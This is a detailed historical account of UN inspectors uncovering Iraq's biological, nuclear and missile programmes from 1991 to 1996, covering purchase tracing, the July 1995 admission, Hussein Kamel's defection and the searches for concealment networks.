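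Governments shared their most sensitive information only once they were satisfied that the inspectors could protect it. UNMOVIC's history still left out the names of supplier countries and companies. Hansard (1995) records that when a British MP asked in April 1995 which Western companies had supplied materials for biological weapons, the minister replied that the government did not comment in detail on what UNSCOM told it about companies. Because of this secrecy, the inspectors kept receiving records, but outsiders could not check their evidence, and companies that had knowingly helped Iraq avoided publicity.

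The inspectors had their own reason to keep the records secret, because Iraqi officials tended to admit only what they thought the inspectors already knew. Iraq knew that some suppliers had talked, but not which ones or what they had revealed. UNMOVIC reports that Iraq often overestimated how much the inspectors knew and named suppliers they had never heard of.

### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth medium

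By 1994 Iraq had claimed for three years that its biological work was only a little military research by ten people at Salman Pak, south-east of Baghdad. That autumn UNSCOM reviewed everything it had learned from inspections, from talks with Iraq and from supporting governments. It also tried to draw up a material balance for the equipment and growth medium that Iraq had acquired. *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, a compilation by the Federation of American Scientists, includes UNSCOM's own description of this review. The review strengthened the suspicion that Al Hakam was a weapons factory, and inspectors then interviewed more than 50 Iraqis to follow it up.

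Inspectors had identified TSMID as the likely buyer but needed to know what it had bought. In December 1994 they wrote to a handful of governments to ask about sales of biological materials to Iraq, according to a summary by the news agency JTA of a New York Times investigation. Israel sent copies of records showing that the British company Oxoid had sold Iraq ten tons of growth medium in the 1980s.

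Inspectors also found growth medium in Iraq in its original packaging, which they used to identify a supplier. The supplier told them the types and quantities it had sold. UNMOVIC does not name the company, so it is unclear whether it was Oxoid.

JTA probably overstates the importance of the Israeli documents when it reports that, without them, the inspectors might have had to clear Iraq. The autumn review had made the inspectors suspicious before they wrote to governments, and the ten tons were only about a quarter of the total. But the documents were hard for Iraq to dispute, because they concerned a sale by a company with no reason to invent it.

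Iraq acknowledged that TSMID had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium in 1988. It said TSMID had bought it for the Ministry of Health, whose hospital laboratories grow bacteria from patients' samples to diagnose infections. UNSCOM's report of April 1995 shows that the purchase was a poor match for that use.

| | What hospitals needed | What TSMID bought in 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Less than 200 kg a year in all Iraq | Nearly 39,000 kg |
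| Packaging | 0.1 to 1 kg | Drums of 25 to 100 kg |
| Types | A range of media | A few, not including those hospitals used most |

The size of the drums matters because growth medium deteriorates quickly once it is opened. A laboratory that uses a few grams at a time would have to throw away most of a 100-kilogram drum, while a factory could empty the whole drum into a fermenter in one go. The types that TSMID bought were suitable for growing anthrax and the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin, both of which Iraq had admitted studying for military purposes.

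UNSCOM found about 22 tonnes of the medium in storage, in the large drums. The other 17 tonnes were missing. Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so they would have needed at least 85 years to use the missing medium, which the manufacturer guaranteed for only four or five years.

The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, which introduces a paper by the former inspector Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, gives a different total of 42 tonnes imported, with 22 found and 20 missing. The totals probably differ because UNSCOM's 39 tonnes covers only what TSMID bought in 1988, while the 42 tonnes covers everything imported before 1991. UNSCOM knew that Iraq had bought more in 1989 and 1990, and about three tonnes from those years would explain both the higher total and the larger missing amount. With either set of figures, far more was missing than hospitals could have used.

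### The story about the hospitals

Iraq called the size of the order and the packaging a one-off mistake. This was hard to believe, because inspectors found that some later purchases had also come in large packages. The Ministry of Health also had its own import office, which kept buying medium in small packages throughout the period. It once ordered a few kilograms each of two media only months after TSMID had bought 2¼ tonnes of the same two. The ministry would not have needed to order more if TSMID had really been buying for it.

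Iraq said that it had sent the missing 17 tonnes to provincial hospitals in unopened drums in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it in the unrest after the Gulf War, along with the records of where it had gone and how much the hospitals had used. Iraq said it had sent none to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. This was suspicious, because a hospital in Baghdad would still have had either the drums or the paperwork. Iraq also hadn't sent the looted hospitals any replacements, although it had tonnes of the same medium in good condition.

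Iraq also produced documents to show that a Ministry of Health store had received the medium and passed some of it on. It later admitted it had "recreated" these documents, and said all the originals had been lost, mislaid or destroyed.

None of this proved that Iraq had made weapons. Bureaucracies make purchasing mistakes, and the riots were real. But a mistaken order would not explain why Iraq had forged papers to account for the purchase.

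### What did not fit at Al Hakam

The missing medium showed that somebody in Iraq had probably been growing bacteria on a large scale, but inspectors still had to work out where. Iraq said that Al Hakam, in the desert south-west of Baghdad, was a plant for single-cell protein, an animal feed made from microbes. Inspectors had already noted its air-defence units, its bunkers, the long distances between its buildings and the poor business case for making feed there in September 1991. They suspected that Iraq intended to use it for weapons later, but thought its safety features were too basic for work with dangerous bacteria.

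Purchase records showed that Iraq had planned a better-protected plant. The original design called for fine filters on the air entering and leaving the animal house. Iraq said these would stop animal diseases from spreading. UNSCOM replied that feeding animals there would not require such a system, but infecting them would. A potential supplier also told UNSCOM that Iraq had ordered similar filters for the laboratory building. Iraq denied this, and when inspectors asked for that building's ventilation plan, Iraq said the page had gone missing.

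Iraq had also lied to its suppliers about where the equipment was going. It bought a fermenter for Al Hakam with an end-user certificate that named a different site and organisation, and did the same for spare parts. No foreign contractor or supplier ever visited Al Hakam. Iraq claimed that the plant was to be one of the largest single-cell protein plants in the world, but could not produce any public announcement about it. Iraq would have had little reason to hide a feed factory from the company supplying its equipment.

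Other purchases by TSMID filled in more of the list of what a biological weapons programme needs:

- *Filling machines.* TSMID bought four in 1989. Iraq acknowledged this only when inspectors showed it evidence, and then said they were for a project at Salman Pak to make biological pesticides, which it had never declared. It claimed that bombing had destroyed the machines, but it had no scrap to show, and it had earlier said that it moved all the equipment out of Salman Pak before the bombing.
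- *A spray dryer.* This machine turns wet bacteria into powder. Iraq gave the same pesticide project as the reason for buying it, but its specifications allowed it to make particles between one and ten thousandths of a millimetre across. That size is suitable for spreading a biological agent in air and not for making pesticides.
- *Anthrax strains.* TSMID tried to order particular strains known to be suitable for weapons. Iraq flatly denied it, although the potential supplier had confirmed the order to UNSCOM.

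Iraq had offered an innocent explanation for each purchase, but together the purchases covered everything needed to produce biological agents. As at Tarmiya, the combination persuaded the inspectors more than any single item did. Tracing purchases also let the inspectors look for pieces that were not at the site, or that Iraq had never managed to buy.

### The admission of July 1995

UNSCOM presented its findings to Iraq in February 1995. Iraq denied everything, and in March it submitted a new declaration that again described research by ten people. UNSCOM thought the declaration was so far from the evidence that it was not worth checking.

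On 10 April UNSCOM gave the Security Council its figures and a fairly cautious conclusion that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had bought the materials to make biological agents and had used some of those materials. UNSCOM gave a much firmer account in October 1996, after Iraq had confessed. In that account, which the British Iraq Inquiry quotes, it said its investigation had led to the "unequivocal conclusion" that Iraq had produced biological weapons. The April wording is probably a better guide to how much the purchases and interviews had proved at the time.

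In May 1995, Iraqi officials told UNSCOM that they could resolve its concerns about biological weapons, but only after it agreed that the other files were closed. At the end of the month they refused to meet the biological experts who had come to Baghdad with Ekéus. His next report, the United Nations' *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995), dated 20 June, stated that the essential parts of the chemical weapons programme had been destroyed and that UNSCOM had essentially finished accounting for the missiles. It also said that governments had sent more documents about the biological programme since April.

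Tariq Aziz told Ekéus that Iraq had found enough in the report to justify addressing the biological question. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted in a short oral presentation that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme and had produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam. It denied putting them into weapons.

UNMOVIC attributes this admission to pressure from inspectors who were investigating the growth medium, among other things. The timing suggests that Iraq's hopes of sanctions relief also mattered, since it had faced the evidence since February but confessed only after it had a favourable report. Without the 17 missing tonnes, however, Iraq would have had little reason to confess.

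The admission also exposed a weakness of the method. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995), UNSCOM's next six-monthly account, published in October, describes the draft declaration that Iraq prepared later in July. Inspectors strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its figures for production and medium use to account for the missing amount. This would not have been hard, because UNSCOM had published the size of the gap in April. Inspectors advised Iraq not to submit the declaration, but Iraq submitted it on 4 August. Thirteen days later, after Hussein Kamel had left for Jordan, Iraq withdrew it and admitted to a much larger programme that included filled weapons.

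### What purchase records could not show

Iraq's records of its foreign purchases were incomplete. In 1991, inspectors found signs that staff at the Rafidain Bank, which handled many of the foreign payments, had burned financial records. When Iraq finally gave inspectors TSMID's ledger of letters of credit in 2002, the serial numbers showed that entries for three years were missing. Even a complete ledger would have left out some small orders, for which TSMID sent money to an Iraqi embassy that usually paid the supplier by cheque. The share of biological purchases paid for this way rose steadily between 1987 and 1990. Hussein Kamel approved the programme's spending himself, with no committee or audit, so inspectors had fewer offices to search for copies.

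Foreign records did not fill all these gaps. In August 1995, after four years of tracing, inspectors obtained papers showing that Iraq's main chemical weapons establishment had made at least $100 million in undeclared purchases.

*Equipment already in Iraq.* Iraq signed a contract for a 5,000-litre fermenter for its biological programme, but the exporting country refused a licence. In November 1988 Iraq instead moved nine large fermenters, with a combined volume of about 14,000 litres, from a veterinary laboratory to Al Hakam. The laboratory had acquired them in 1983 as part of a vaccine production line, so anyone searching for sales to Al Hakam or to TSMID would have missed them. Export controls had blocked the sale as intended, but they also pushed Iraq towards equipment that was harder to trace. An Iraqi company supplied Al Hakam's ventilation equipment, so there was no foreign seller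 to ask about it.

Once inspectors knew about the transfer, details of old sales could still help them check Iraq's account. Iraq claimed that the vaccine line had never worked properly and cited a dispute with its foreign supplier. Information from the supplier showed that the dispute was about the building, not the fermenters.

*A purchase record does not show that the goods were used.* More than half of the growth medium was still in its drums in 1995, and Iraq was known to order more of some goods than it needed to guard against export controls. The spray dryer is a stronger example, because UNSCOM considered such dryers crucial for making durable biological weapons, yet neither it nor UNMOVIC ever found evidence that Iraq had dried an agent in bulk. Iraq said it had been unable to get the special dryers it needed, and UNMOVIC agreed that some of Iraq's attempts to buy them had failed.

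The quantities could mislead in the same way. Iraq had more than 200 tonnes each of two ingredients of VX, enough to make over 400 tonnes of it, or about a hundred times the 3.9 tonnes Iraq eventually declared. The stocks set an upper limit on production and gave inspectors good reason to ask what had happened to the ingredients, but they could not show how much VX Iraq had made.

### Notices for new imports

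Inspectors could not recover burned files, but they could try to record new purchases as they happened. The Security Council approved a system for this in resolution 1051 in March 1996, more than four years after asking for one. UNSCOM and the IAEA had spent much of that time consulting export-control experts and drawing up detailed lists of goods. The system had not seemed urgent, because sanctions blocked most of the trade it would cover. But some dual-use goods, such as vaccines, were still entering Iraq legally, and the inspectors wanted the system working before the Council relaxed the sanctions.

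Before a shipment of listed goods left, Iraq and the exporting country's government each had to separately notify a joint office of UNSCOM and the IAEA. If only one notice arrived, somebody had made a mistake or was hiding the sale. Inspectors could examine the goods at the border, follow them to the declared user, tag them and include them in later visits. They could also search border crossings without notice for goods that nobody had reported. UNSCOM expected no more than 2,000 shipments in a normal year, few enough for a small staff to handle.

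Resolution 1051 left governments to decide what their companies could sell, and the joint office only received information. But the office could check claims that a licensing officer abroad had to take on trust. A false end-user certificate had worked in the 1980s because nobody went to the named factory to see whether the fermenter was there.

UNSCOM wanted inspectors inside Iraq to watch the technologies that Iraq had already mastered, since it could restart that work without help. For imports, it recommended concentrating on goods Iraq could not make itself, because foreign purchases mattered most there. This distinction was one reason UNSCOM cared so much about the history of programmes that had already ended.

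Between 1996 and 1998 inspectors found no evidence that Iraq had tried to use declared imports for forbidden weapons. They did find listed goods that nobody had reported. Iraqi factories said they had bought these on the "local market", meaning from private Iraqi traders who had imported them. Inspectors knew the names of the state agencies that the old network had depended on, but now they had to follow many small firms as well.

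Iraq kept buying missile parts despite a complete trade ban. Between 1993 and 1995, a foreign agent working for Iraqi missile establishments opened an office and several bank accounts abroad, bought guidance components and sent them through a third country. Iraq handed over the parts it had already received only after officials in that country intercepted one of the shipments.

The notification system became much weaker when the inspectors left in December 1998. Exporting governments kept sending notices. Iraq stopped sending its own but kept preparing them, and handed them over when inspectors returned in 2002. In the meantime, nobody was there to check the goods. During those years, a state trading company imported at least 380 engines from SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles through a private Iraqi firm and a foreign one. Iraq used some of its imports from this period to build the Al Samoud-2,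 a missile that UNMOVIC ruled was forbidden in February 2003.

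## Questioning scientists and using a defector

In the summer of 1991 Iraqi officials had no practice at answering inspectors' questions. Most of the senior nuclear scientists spoke excellent English, and Kay told the Yale-UN Oral History Project that they would get caught up in a technical conversation and say more than they should have. By 1995, after four years of questioning, officials usually revealed little.

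### Jaffar's account

One night that summer, Kay and his colleagues went to see Jaffar Dhia Jaffar at the ministry that ran Iraq's military industries. They worked through a list of questions and were about to leave, close to midnight, when Jaffar remarked that Iraq, which still denied having a weapons programme, could have made a nuclear weapon if it had wanted to. He then explained, unprompted and in full technical detail, how Iraq would have done it. Kay was astonished, because some of the details could be learned only by doing the work.

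Kay guessed that Jaffar talked out of pride. Jaffar had once worked at CERN, and Kay thought he could have been one of the world's leading physicists if he had stayed in the West. He had spent years on a secret project that cut him off from his friends and his reputation, and Kay thought he wanted the inspectors to know how good he was. What Jaffar said gave them new things to look for, but because he had spoken hypothetically, Iraq could keep up its denial. The inspectors needed the documents they seized that September to prove that the work had taken place.

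By about the end of that mission, after another Iraqi had made a serious slip, Iraq began insisting that its staff speak only Arabic and that its own interpreters translate. The rule gave scientists time to think while the interpreter spoke, and put an official in the room who heard every answer and could soften it. Kay's teams never again had such free access to the scientists.

### Who asked, and how they checked the answers

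Interviewers could use a scientist's slip only if they recognised it, and very few IAEA staff had ever worked on a weapon. The agency therefore needed experts from national weapons laboratories, whom it did not know and did not entirely trust. In the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Rolf Ekeus* (1998), UNSCOM's chairman describes how few weapons experts were available. Only the five recognised nuclear powers admitted to having nuclear weapons experts, and China lent none for the teams. Six or seven countries supplied nearly all the biologists. Ekéus understood why governments hesitated to lend their experts, because people who work together every day keep their national secrets for a month or two and then start telling each other how they did things at home.

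UNSCOM kept a small core group in New York for each type of weapon, so that somebody remembered what Iraq had told earlier teams. These groups could also use details that would mean nothing to most listeners. If a defector mentioned someone in passing, an analyst with the whole file might know where that person had worked before.

Inspectors then compared the answers with other evidence. In 1991, Iraq denied that it had tried to enrich uranium with lasers. According to Albright, governments told the IAEA in May 1994 that Iraq had tried, and an inspection team asked again that summer. Iraqi officials denied it for four days, then admitted that the country's atomic energy commission had assigned the work to a laser section in 1981. The project had achieved very little, and inspectors found no sign that it had ever separated any uranium. Iraq had lied about a failed project almost as stubbornly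 as it lied about its successful ones, so inspectors could not judge a project's importance by how hard Iraq tried to hide it.

Inspectors also couldn't rely on witnesses agreeing with each other. A briefing by UNSCOM (1998) describes Iraq's account of how it had secretly destroyed some missile launchers. Iraq changed the date it gave to October 1991 only after aerial photographs showed that nothing had been destroyed at the sites at the time it first claimed. Until August 1997, it had coached the people UNSCOM interviewed to support the false version. More interviews would only have produced more agreement, so inspectors needed evidence that Iraq did not control to disprove the account.

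### August 1995

Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had supervised the weapons programmes as minister of industry and military industrialisation. He defected to Jordan on 8 August 1995.

Iraq then dropped its 31 August deadline for progress on sanctions and invited Ekéus to Baghdad, as MEES's *Husain Kamil's Defection Dampens Hopes Of Lifting Of Sanctions* (1995) reported. On 17 August it withdrew its latest biological declaration and admitted that it had filled weapons with biological agents. Ekéus later told Middle East Quarterly that these included hundreds of aircraft bombs and 25 missile warheads. Iraq also told the visitors about a crash programme, begun in 1990, to build a nuclear bomb from reactor fuel.

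On 20 August, as the UNSCOM and IAEA delegation was finishing its visit, Iraq led it to a large store of papers at a farm known as Haider House. The IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996) shows that the papers included a great deal of nuclear documentation, including centrifuge drawings and some 50,000 microfiche cards. Kay recalled that they mainly concerned biological weapons, but he had left the agency more than three years earlier. With later additions, the agency had almost the complete series of 1,572 technical reports from the nuclear weapons project. It also had nine kilometres of microfilm, and a year after the defection it had only begun to sort the first 15 per cent. Albright puts the nuclear documents that Iraq handed over after the defection at more than 500,000 pages. Iraq also gave up 17 tonnes of maraging steel and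 enough carbon fibre for over a thousand centrifuges.

Iraq said that Kamel had hidden all this on his own authority. MEES's *The Political Scene* (1995) called this explanation unconvincing, but an official Iraqi paper, Al-Saadi's *The Concealment Theory and Priority Issues* (1998), still maintained that the government had learned of Kamel's hoard only when he fled. The story let Iraq release the papers without admitting that the state had lied. Iraq later acknowledged that it had decided in 1991 to limit what it disclosed, which is hard to reconcile with this story.

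Iraq made its main disclosures and handed over the papers before Kamel had told the inspectors anything, because it feared what he would say. Ekéus did not meet him until the evening of 22 August, in Amman.

### The crash programme

In August 1990 Iraq's own enrichment plants were still years from producing enough uranium for a bomb. But Tuwaitha held French and Soviet reactor fuel that the IAEA regularly checked. Albright lists 175 fuel elements, containing 39.5 kilograms of uranium with an average enrichment of 84 per cent. About two weeks after the invasion of Kuwait, Iraq's leaders decided to use this fuel for a weapon, and Kamel ordered his staff to finish within six months.

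The plan had three main steps:

1. Chemists would dissolve the fuel in a shielded building at Tuwaitha and extract the uranium.
2. Engineers would take the Soviet-supplied part, which was less enriched, and raise it to 93 per cent in a specially built group of 50 centrifuges.
3. Another team would turn the uranium into metal for the core of the bomb.

Iraq planned to process one fuel element a day, so the whole stock would have taken almost six months. Iraq could therefore have processed most of the fuel between two of the IAEA's twice-yearly visits.

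By mid-January 1991 the extraction line was ready, and workers had cut the ends off one fresh fuel element before the bombing wrecked the building. The centrifuges were much further behind, because only about 20 of the 50 rotors in stock were good enough. Iraq expected to start feeding uranium into them in July and to need another three to six months, so even on its own schedule it would not have had the enriched material before October 1991.

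Estimates of when Iraq would have had a bomb differ. The IAEA thought that, if everything had worked, Iraq could have had enough uranium for one low-yield device by the end of 1991. Several inspectors told Albright that the device could have been ready by then, or even by the middle of the year. Iraqi scientists said they could not have assembled it before the end of 1992. The date depends on how quickly Iraq would have solved its remaining problems with the explosives and with the part that starts the chain reaction, which nobody can know. The bomb would not have fitted an Al-Hussein missile, because the design was about 120 centimetres across and the missile needed one of 70 to 80.

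Inspectors had accounted for all of this fuel after the war. Blix told the Security Council in October 1995 that it was still there only because the bombing had destroyed the equipment for processing it, and that Iraq had not been respecting its legal commitments. According to an IAEA report circulated by the United Nations (1995), Iraq had claimed until shortly before the defection that some records were missing because the invasion of Kuwait had almost halted its atomic energy commission's work.

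### Three hours in Amman

UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) records the meeting with Kamel. Ekéus came with Zifferero and Nikita Smidovich, an UNSCOM missile specialist. Smidovich took the notes, and a member of the Jordanian royal court interpreted.

Kamel confirmed that the main centre for centrifuge work was at Rashdiya, on the northern edge of Baghdad, and that Iraq had pointed inspectors to Tuwaitha to divert attention. Zifferero had brought up Rashdiya by name, so the agency evidently suspected this already. Inspectors had learned about the crash programme, the most startling part of the nuclear programme, from the Iraqi government. When Zifferero described it, Kamel said it was "not true", although according to Albright he had ordered it himself. He may have wanted to distance himself from it, or he may have been objecting to a detail lost in interpretation, since he went on to say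 that Iraq had already decided to use the French uranium once the centrifuges were ready.

The questions were sometimes leading. Kamel said Iraq had put biological agents into very few missile warheads. Ekéus asked, "25?", and Kamel said yes. Iraq had just disclosed its filled weapons, so the answer added little to what Ekéus knew. An open question would have shown whether Kamel knew the number himself.

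His most important statement, according to the note, was that "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed." He added that he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself. Iraq had kept missile blueprints, production moulds and microfiches, along with two Scud launchers, as a first step towards restarting production. He also told the inspectors that they underestimated how effective they had been.

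UNSCOM could not close its files on the basis of Kamel's testimony. He gave no quantities and brought no papers, and a material balance needs numbers. He first said that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after inspections began, then moments later seemed to say it had done so before. The Wilson Center's *Saddam Hussein Meeting with Ba'ath Party Members* (1995) gives his claim some support. It summarises a recording from 19 June in which Saddam tells party members that Iraq has no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But the inspectors did not have that recording, and Saddam could have been misleading his own party.

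Ekéus publicly confirmed the next day that he had met Kamel, as Reuters' *Jordan* (1995) recorded, but the UN note of the meeting stayed confidential. Newsweek obtained it in early 2003 and reported that, to bluff Iraq into disclosing more, inspectors had kept quiet about Kamel's claim that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. Democracy Now!'s *Top Iraqi Defector Says Iraq Destroyed Its Wmds* (2003) points out that President Bush, his secretary of state Colin Powell and the British prime minister Tony Blair had all cited Kamel when arguing for war. They cited his revelations about the programmes without mentioning that he had said they were over. A CIA spokesman called the Newsweek story "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue". Newsweek had also reported that Kamel told the CIA and British intelligence the same thing. The UN note cannot confirm this because it covers only what he told the inspectors.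 Searches after the invasion found no stockpiles, so he appears to have been right on the main point.

### How much the defection was worth

Iraq's ambassador to the UN often claimed that UNSCOM had learned everything from the Iraqi government. Ekéus rejected this and credited the inspectors with most of the work. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he was right about the production of biological agents, since Iraq had admitted to it on 1 July, five weeks before Kamel left.

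The filled weapons are different because Iraq denied them in July and on 4 August, then admitted them nine days after Kamel reached Jordan. Inspectors had produced no new evidence in between that would explain the change. Their earlier work still mattered, because Kamel was dangerous to Iraq only if he could talk to people who knew enough to question him and had the right to check his answers inside Iraq.

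The defection added detail to what inspectors already largely knew about the nuclear programme. Blix said that no unknown installations had come to light and that the revelations were unlikely to change his 1994 conclusion that the essential parts of the programme had been found and eliminated. But he was defending his agency's record, and the agency had missed the plan for the fuel. In September 1995 Iraq also admitted for the first time that it had been trying to build a bomb, after previously admitting only to studying what a bomb would require. Its nuclear declaration grew from 72 pages in May 1992 to more than a thousand in the draft it submitted in March 1996.

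The papers also made later interviews much more productive. In September 1995 Iraqi staff told an IAEA team that they had never tried to buy anything for an advanced type of centrifuge with a long rotor. Drawings from the farm showed that Iraq's interest had gone well beyond calculations. When the next team asked in October, the Iraqis admitted that they had looked for a way to make bellows, the flexible joints such a rotor needs, and that a foreign consultant had given them three samples.

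### Frightened witnesses and false ones

Even then, some scientists held back. In November 1995 General Amer Rashid, the minister who handled the technical talks, told the IAEA that he and Tariq Aziz had repeatedly urged the heads of the old nuclear programme to tell everything. He said not everyone had yet realised that Kamel's orders to conceal the truth no longer applied. It suited Iraq to blame Kamel again, but scientists who had spent four years under orders to lie had good reason to wonder whether the new instruction would last.

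UNSCOM built special rooms in its Baghdad centre where its staff could talk without Iraqi intelligence listening, but it had no comparable way to protect Iraqis who answered questions honestly and then went home. The commander at Falluja was reportedly killed just for letting inspectors climb a water tower. Kamel accepted assurances from Baghdad and returned with his brother in early 1996, and Saddam's secret services killed them both, according to Asia Times' *Selective reading and choice friends* (2003). Anyone who wants insiders to come forward, including staff at AI companies, must first work out how to protect them.

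Witnesses who had left Iraq were safer to talk to but not always reliable. Ekéus found many defectors very bad with maps. Asked how far they had driven after a turning, they might say two hundred metres, or perhaps a thousand. Others passed on fabricated information. In Amman, Zifferero showed Kamel a page that the IAEA had received by fax in April 1995, supposedly a letter to Kamel from a member of a secret committee. Kamel pointed out that the opening phrase and the date were wrong, and Zifferero said the IAEA had also concluded that the letter was fake.

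Zifferero connected the page with Khidhir Hamza, a nuclear official who had left Iraq. Kamel called Hamza a "professional liar" who had been useless at his job. But Albright cites Hamza repeatedly on the history of the enrichment programme, usually alongside Iraqi declarations or documents. Kamel's contempt for a former subordinate does not prove Hamza wrong, and inspectors had to test each man's claims separately.

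Inspectors could test some of Kamel's claims only by searching, and he told Ekéus that he thought they would have "a new war of searches". He said that the Special Guards, who protected Saddam, were hiding the two launchers together with computer disks about the nuclear programme, and that Saddam's son Qusay knew where. He also said that employees of the military industries had taken documents home as instructed.

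## Searching for the people who hid the evidence, 1996 to 1998

Kamel expected "a new war of searches", and it began within seven months of the meeting in Amman. Until then UNSCOM had mostly looked for weapons, equipment and papers. The store at the Haider farm showed that somebody had collected these, moved them around and guarded them for four years without the inspectors noticing. From early 1996 UNSCOM looked for the people who did the hiding. It hoped these people would lead inspectors to whatever was still hidden, or that Iraq would at least explain how the concealment had worked and prove that it had stopped.

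UNSCOM also had reason to distrust its favourable June 1995 report on the missile and chemical files. It later learned, as Butler (1998) describes in *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation To The UN Security Council*, that Iraq had secretly flight-tested a converted anti-aircraft missile in 1993 and 1994. Iraq had also tried to copy the Scud's gyroscopes, using people and factories that UNSCOM was monitoring at the time. The intercepted shipment of guidance parts, which included gyroscopes, became known in November 1995, three months after Iraq said it had stopped hiding things.

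### What UNSCOM knew about the organisation

One of the papers from the farm was a progress report from Al-Atheer, the nuclear weapons site. According to UNSCOM's history of the inquiry, which Türk and van Walsum circulated, the report showed how the plant had carried out orders from a high-level committee in April 1991. Staff had to remove evidence, send documents to hiding places, alter the buildings, invent cover stories and rehearse with mock inspections. After the truck chase at Falluja, Iraq set up another committee under Tariq Aziz. UNSCOM understood that this committee had decided to destroy weapons secretly that July.

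To work out who had followed such orders, UNSCOM asked what carrying them out required. Choosing which machine tools to keep required engineers, which pointed to the military industries. Buying parts abroad required front companies, which the Mukhabarat, the main intelligence service, had run in the 1980s. Moving the goods required trucks, and drivers whom the leadership trusted completely. Aerial photographs from 1991 showed that vehicles of the Special Republican Guard, the force that protected Saddam, had moved nuclear equipment away from the inspectors.

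UNSCOM thought the Special Security Organization directed the concealment. Saddam's son Qusay ran the agency, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq*. The evidence for its role was thinner than for the others. The Iraq Inquiry notes that UNSCOM wrote only that the agency "appeared" to provide overall direction.

The best-documented case involved Izzadin al-Majid, a major in the Special Republican Guard. In July 1991 his superiors told him to take delivery of tools and parts for making Scud engines, which Iraq later claimed to have destroyed that month. He hid them at his villa in a Baghdad suburb until March 1992, when the guard took them away. UNSCOM learned this from the major and others who took part. Iraq then said the goods had come from a desert site called Al Alam, where it had sent ten truckloads. Photographs from early July 1991 showed more than 100 vehicles there.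 Iraq never explained the rest, and said it had no records of their journeys. Such records may never have existed, because inspectors found that convoys under Special Security control could pass through checkpoints without papers.

Photographs also cast doubt on Iraq's account of the farm. They showed about ten shipping containers there on 26 July 1995. By 9 August, the day after Kamel fled, the containers were gone, trucks were coming and going, and crates stood outside. Iraq said the containers had carried potatoes, but photographs from other years showed no containers at harvest time. Iraqi officials first claimed that a girlfriend of Kamel's had told them about the papers a day before the handover. They later admitted that the government had told them to invent this story to keep inspectors from looking into the security services. The farm's manager said that Special Security had seized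 it ten days before UNSCOM saw it, which would have left plenty of time to sort the papers.

### Provoking a reaction

The inspectors expected their arrival at a barracks of the Special Republican Guard to worry anyone who was hiding something, and they planned to watch what that person did next. Some inspectors called this "shaking the tree". They could not expect to find a missile just by walking in.

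A team would arrive without notice at a site connected with the security units, often one that handled transport or communications. While the guards argued at the gate, an American U-2 aircraft flying for UNSCOM photographed the units' other sites. UNSCOM also listened to the units' radio traffic, with help from supporting governments. Even if the guards refused entry, the inspectors could benefit: if UNSCOM saw trucks leave a depot across town soon after the team arrived, it had a new place to look and some idea of who gave the orders.

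During the stand-offs of June 1996, photographs showed vehicles moving at Special Security and Special Republican Guard sites next to presidential areas. Inspectors saw convoys react the same way in 1997. UNSCOM took these movements as evidence that Iraq was still hiding forbidden items.

As Saddam's bodyguard, the Special Republican Guard had to conceal where he slept, how he travelled and how his guards communicated, whether or not it was also hiding missiles. Seeing its trucks move was therefore weak evidence of hidden weapons. Suppose an analyst puts the probability that the guard is hiding weapons at 50 per cent. If the guard would send out trucks nine times in ten when hiding weapons, and eight times in ten when only protecting the president, seeing trucks raises that probability to about 53 per cent. To learn more, the inspectors had to stop a truck and look inside, which they never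 managed to do.

### March and June 1996

The first of these searches ran from 8 to 17 March 1996. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996), published that April, records that the team visited 14 sites and had to wait outside five of them, for 17, 12, 3, 3 and 4 hours. Iraq ended the last delay only when the inspectors made clear they were about to leave.

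According to *A Chronology of Diminishing Response* (Saiontz, 1997), inspectors at the first site reported that somebody had recently removed all the important information. UNSCOM pointed out that after such delays, one of which lasted 17 hours, it could not tell whether forbidden items had been there when the team arrived.

Another team arrived in June, and Iraq refused it entry to four of six sites. On 12 June the Security Council passed resolution 1060, which demanded immediate access, and Iraq turned the team away again the next day. Inspectors watched some of the sites around the clock, and on 14 June they sent a helicopter to look at two of them. Iraq had received the flight plan the day before and had not objected, but the Iraqi pilot on board refused to let the crew fly over the first site because it was "sensitive". The United Nations' *Report by the Chief Inspector of UNSCOM 150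 on the helicopter incident* (1996) describes the flight.

Iraq may have refused the inspectors entry because it was nervous about a coup, not because it was hiding missiles. That month, its security services were breaking up a plot that the CIA had supported, and foreigners, some of them American, were asking to enter the barracks of the president's bodyguard. The refusals still plainly violated the Council's resolutions.

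### Special rules for sensitive sites

Ekéus flew to Baghdad and on 22 June reached an agreement with Aziz. Iraq promised immediate, unconditional access to every site, and UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's legitimate security concerns. At sites Iraq called sensitive, a small group, normally four inspectors, would go in first and judge whether a full search was needed. Iraq also accepted for the first time that UNSCOM could investigate concealment.

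Iraq used the term "sensitive" for sites belonging to the Mukhabarat, the General Security Service, the Special Security Organization, the Republican Guard and the Special Republican Guard. The Washington Institute, an American research centre, lists four of these five as the bodies that UNSCOM suspected of hiding weapons. The gentler rules therefore covered most of the places the inspectors wanted to search.

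Ekéus later told the Iraq Inquiry that the rules guaranteed that inspections of such sites would take place, though with some delay. A paper released by the US Department of Defense suggests that he had little choice, because he believed he had no other way to make Iraq comply. That belief was reasonable, given how the Council had responded to Iraq. Saiontz shows that the Council had last found Iraq in "material breach" of the cease-fire in June 1993. Ekéus explained to the Yale-UN Oral History Project that a material breach would end the cease-fire and make it legal to use force again. In March 1996 the Council had expressed only "growing concern", and resolution 1060 contained no threat.

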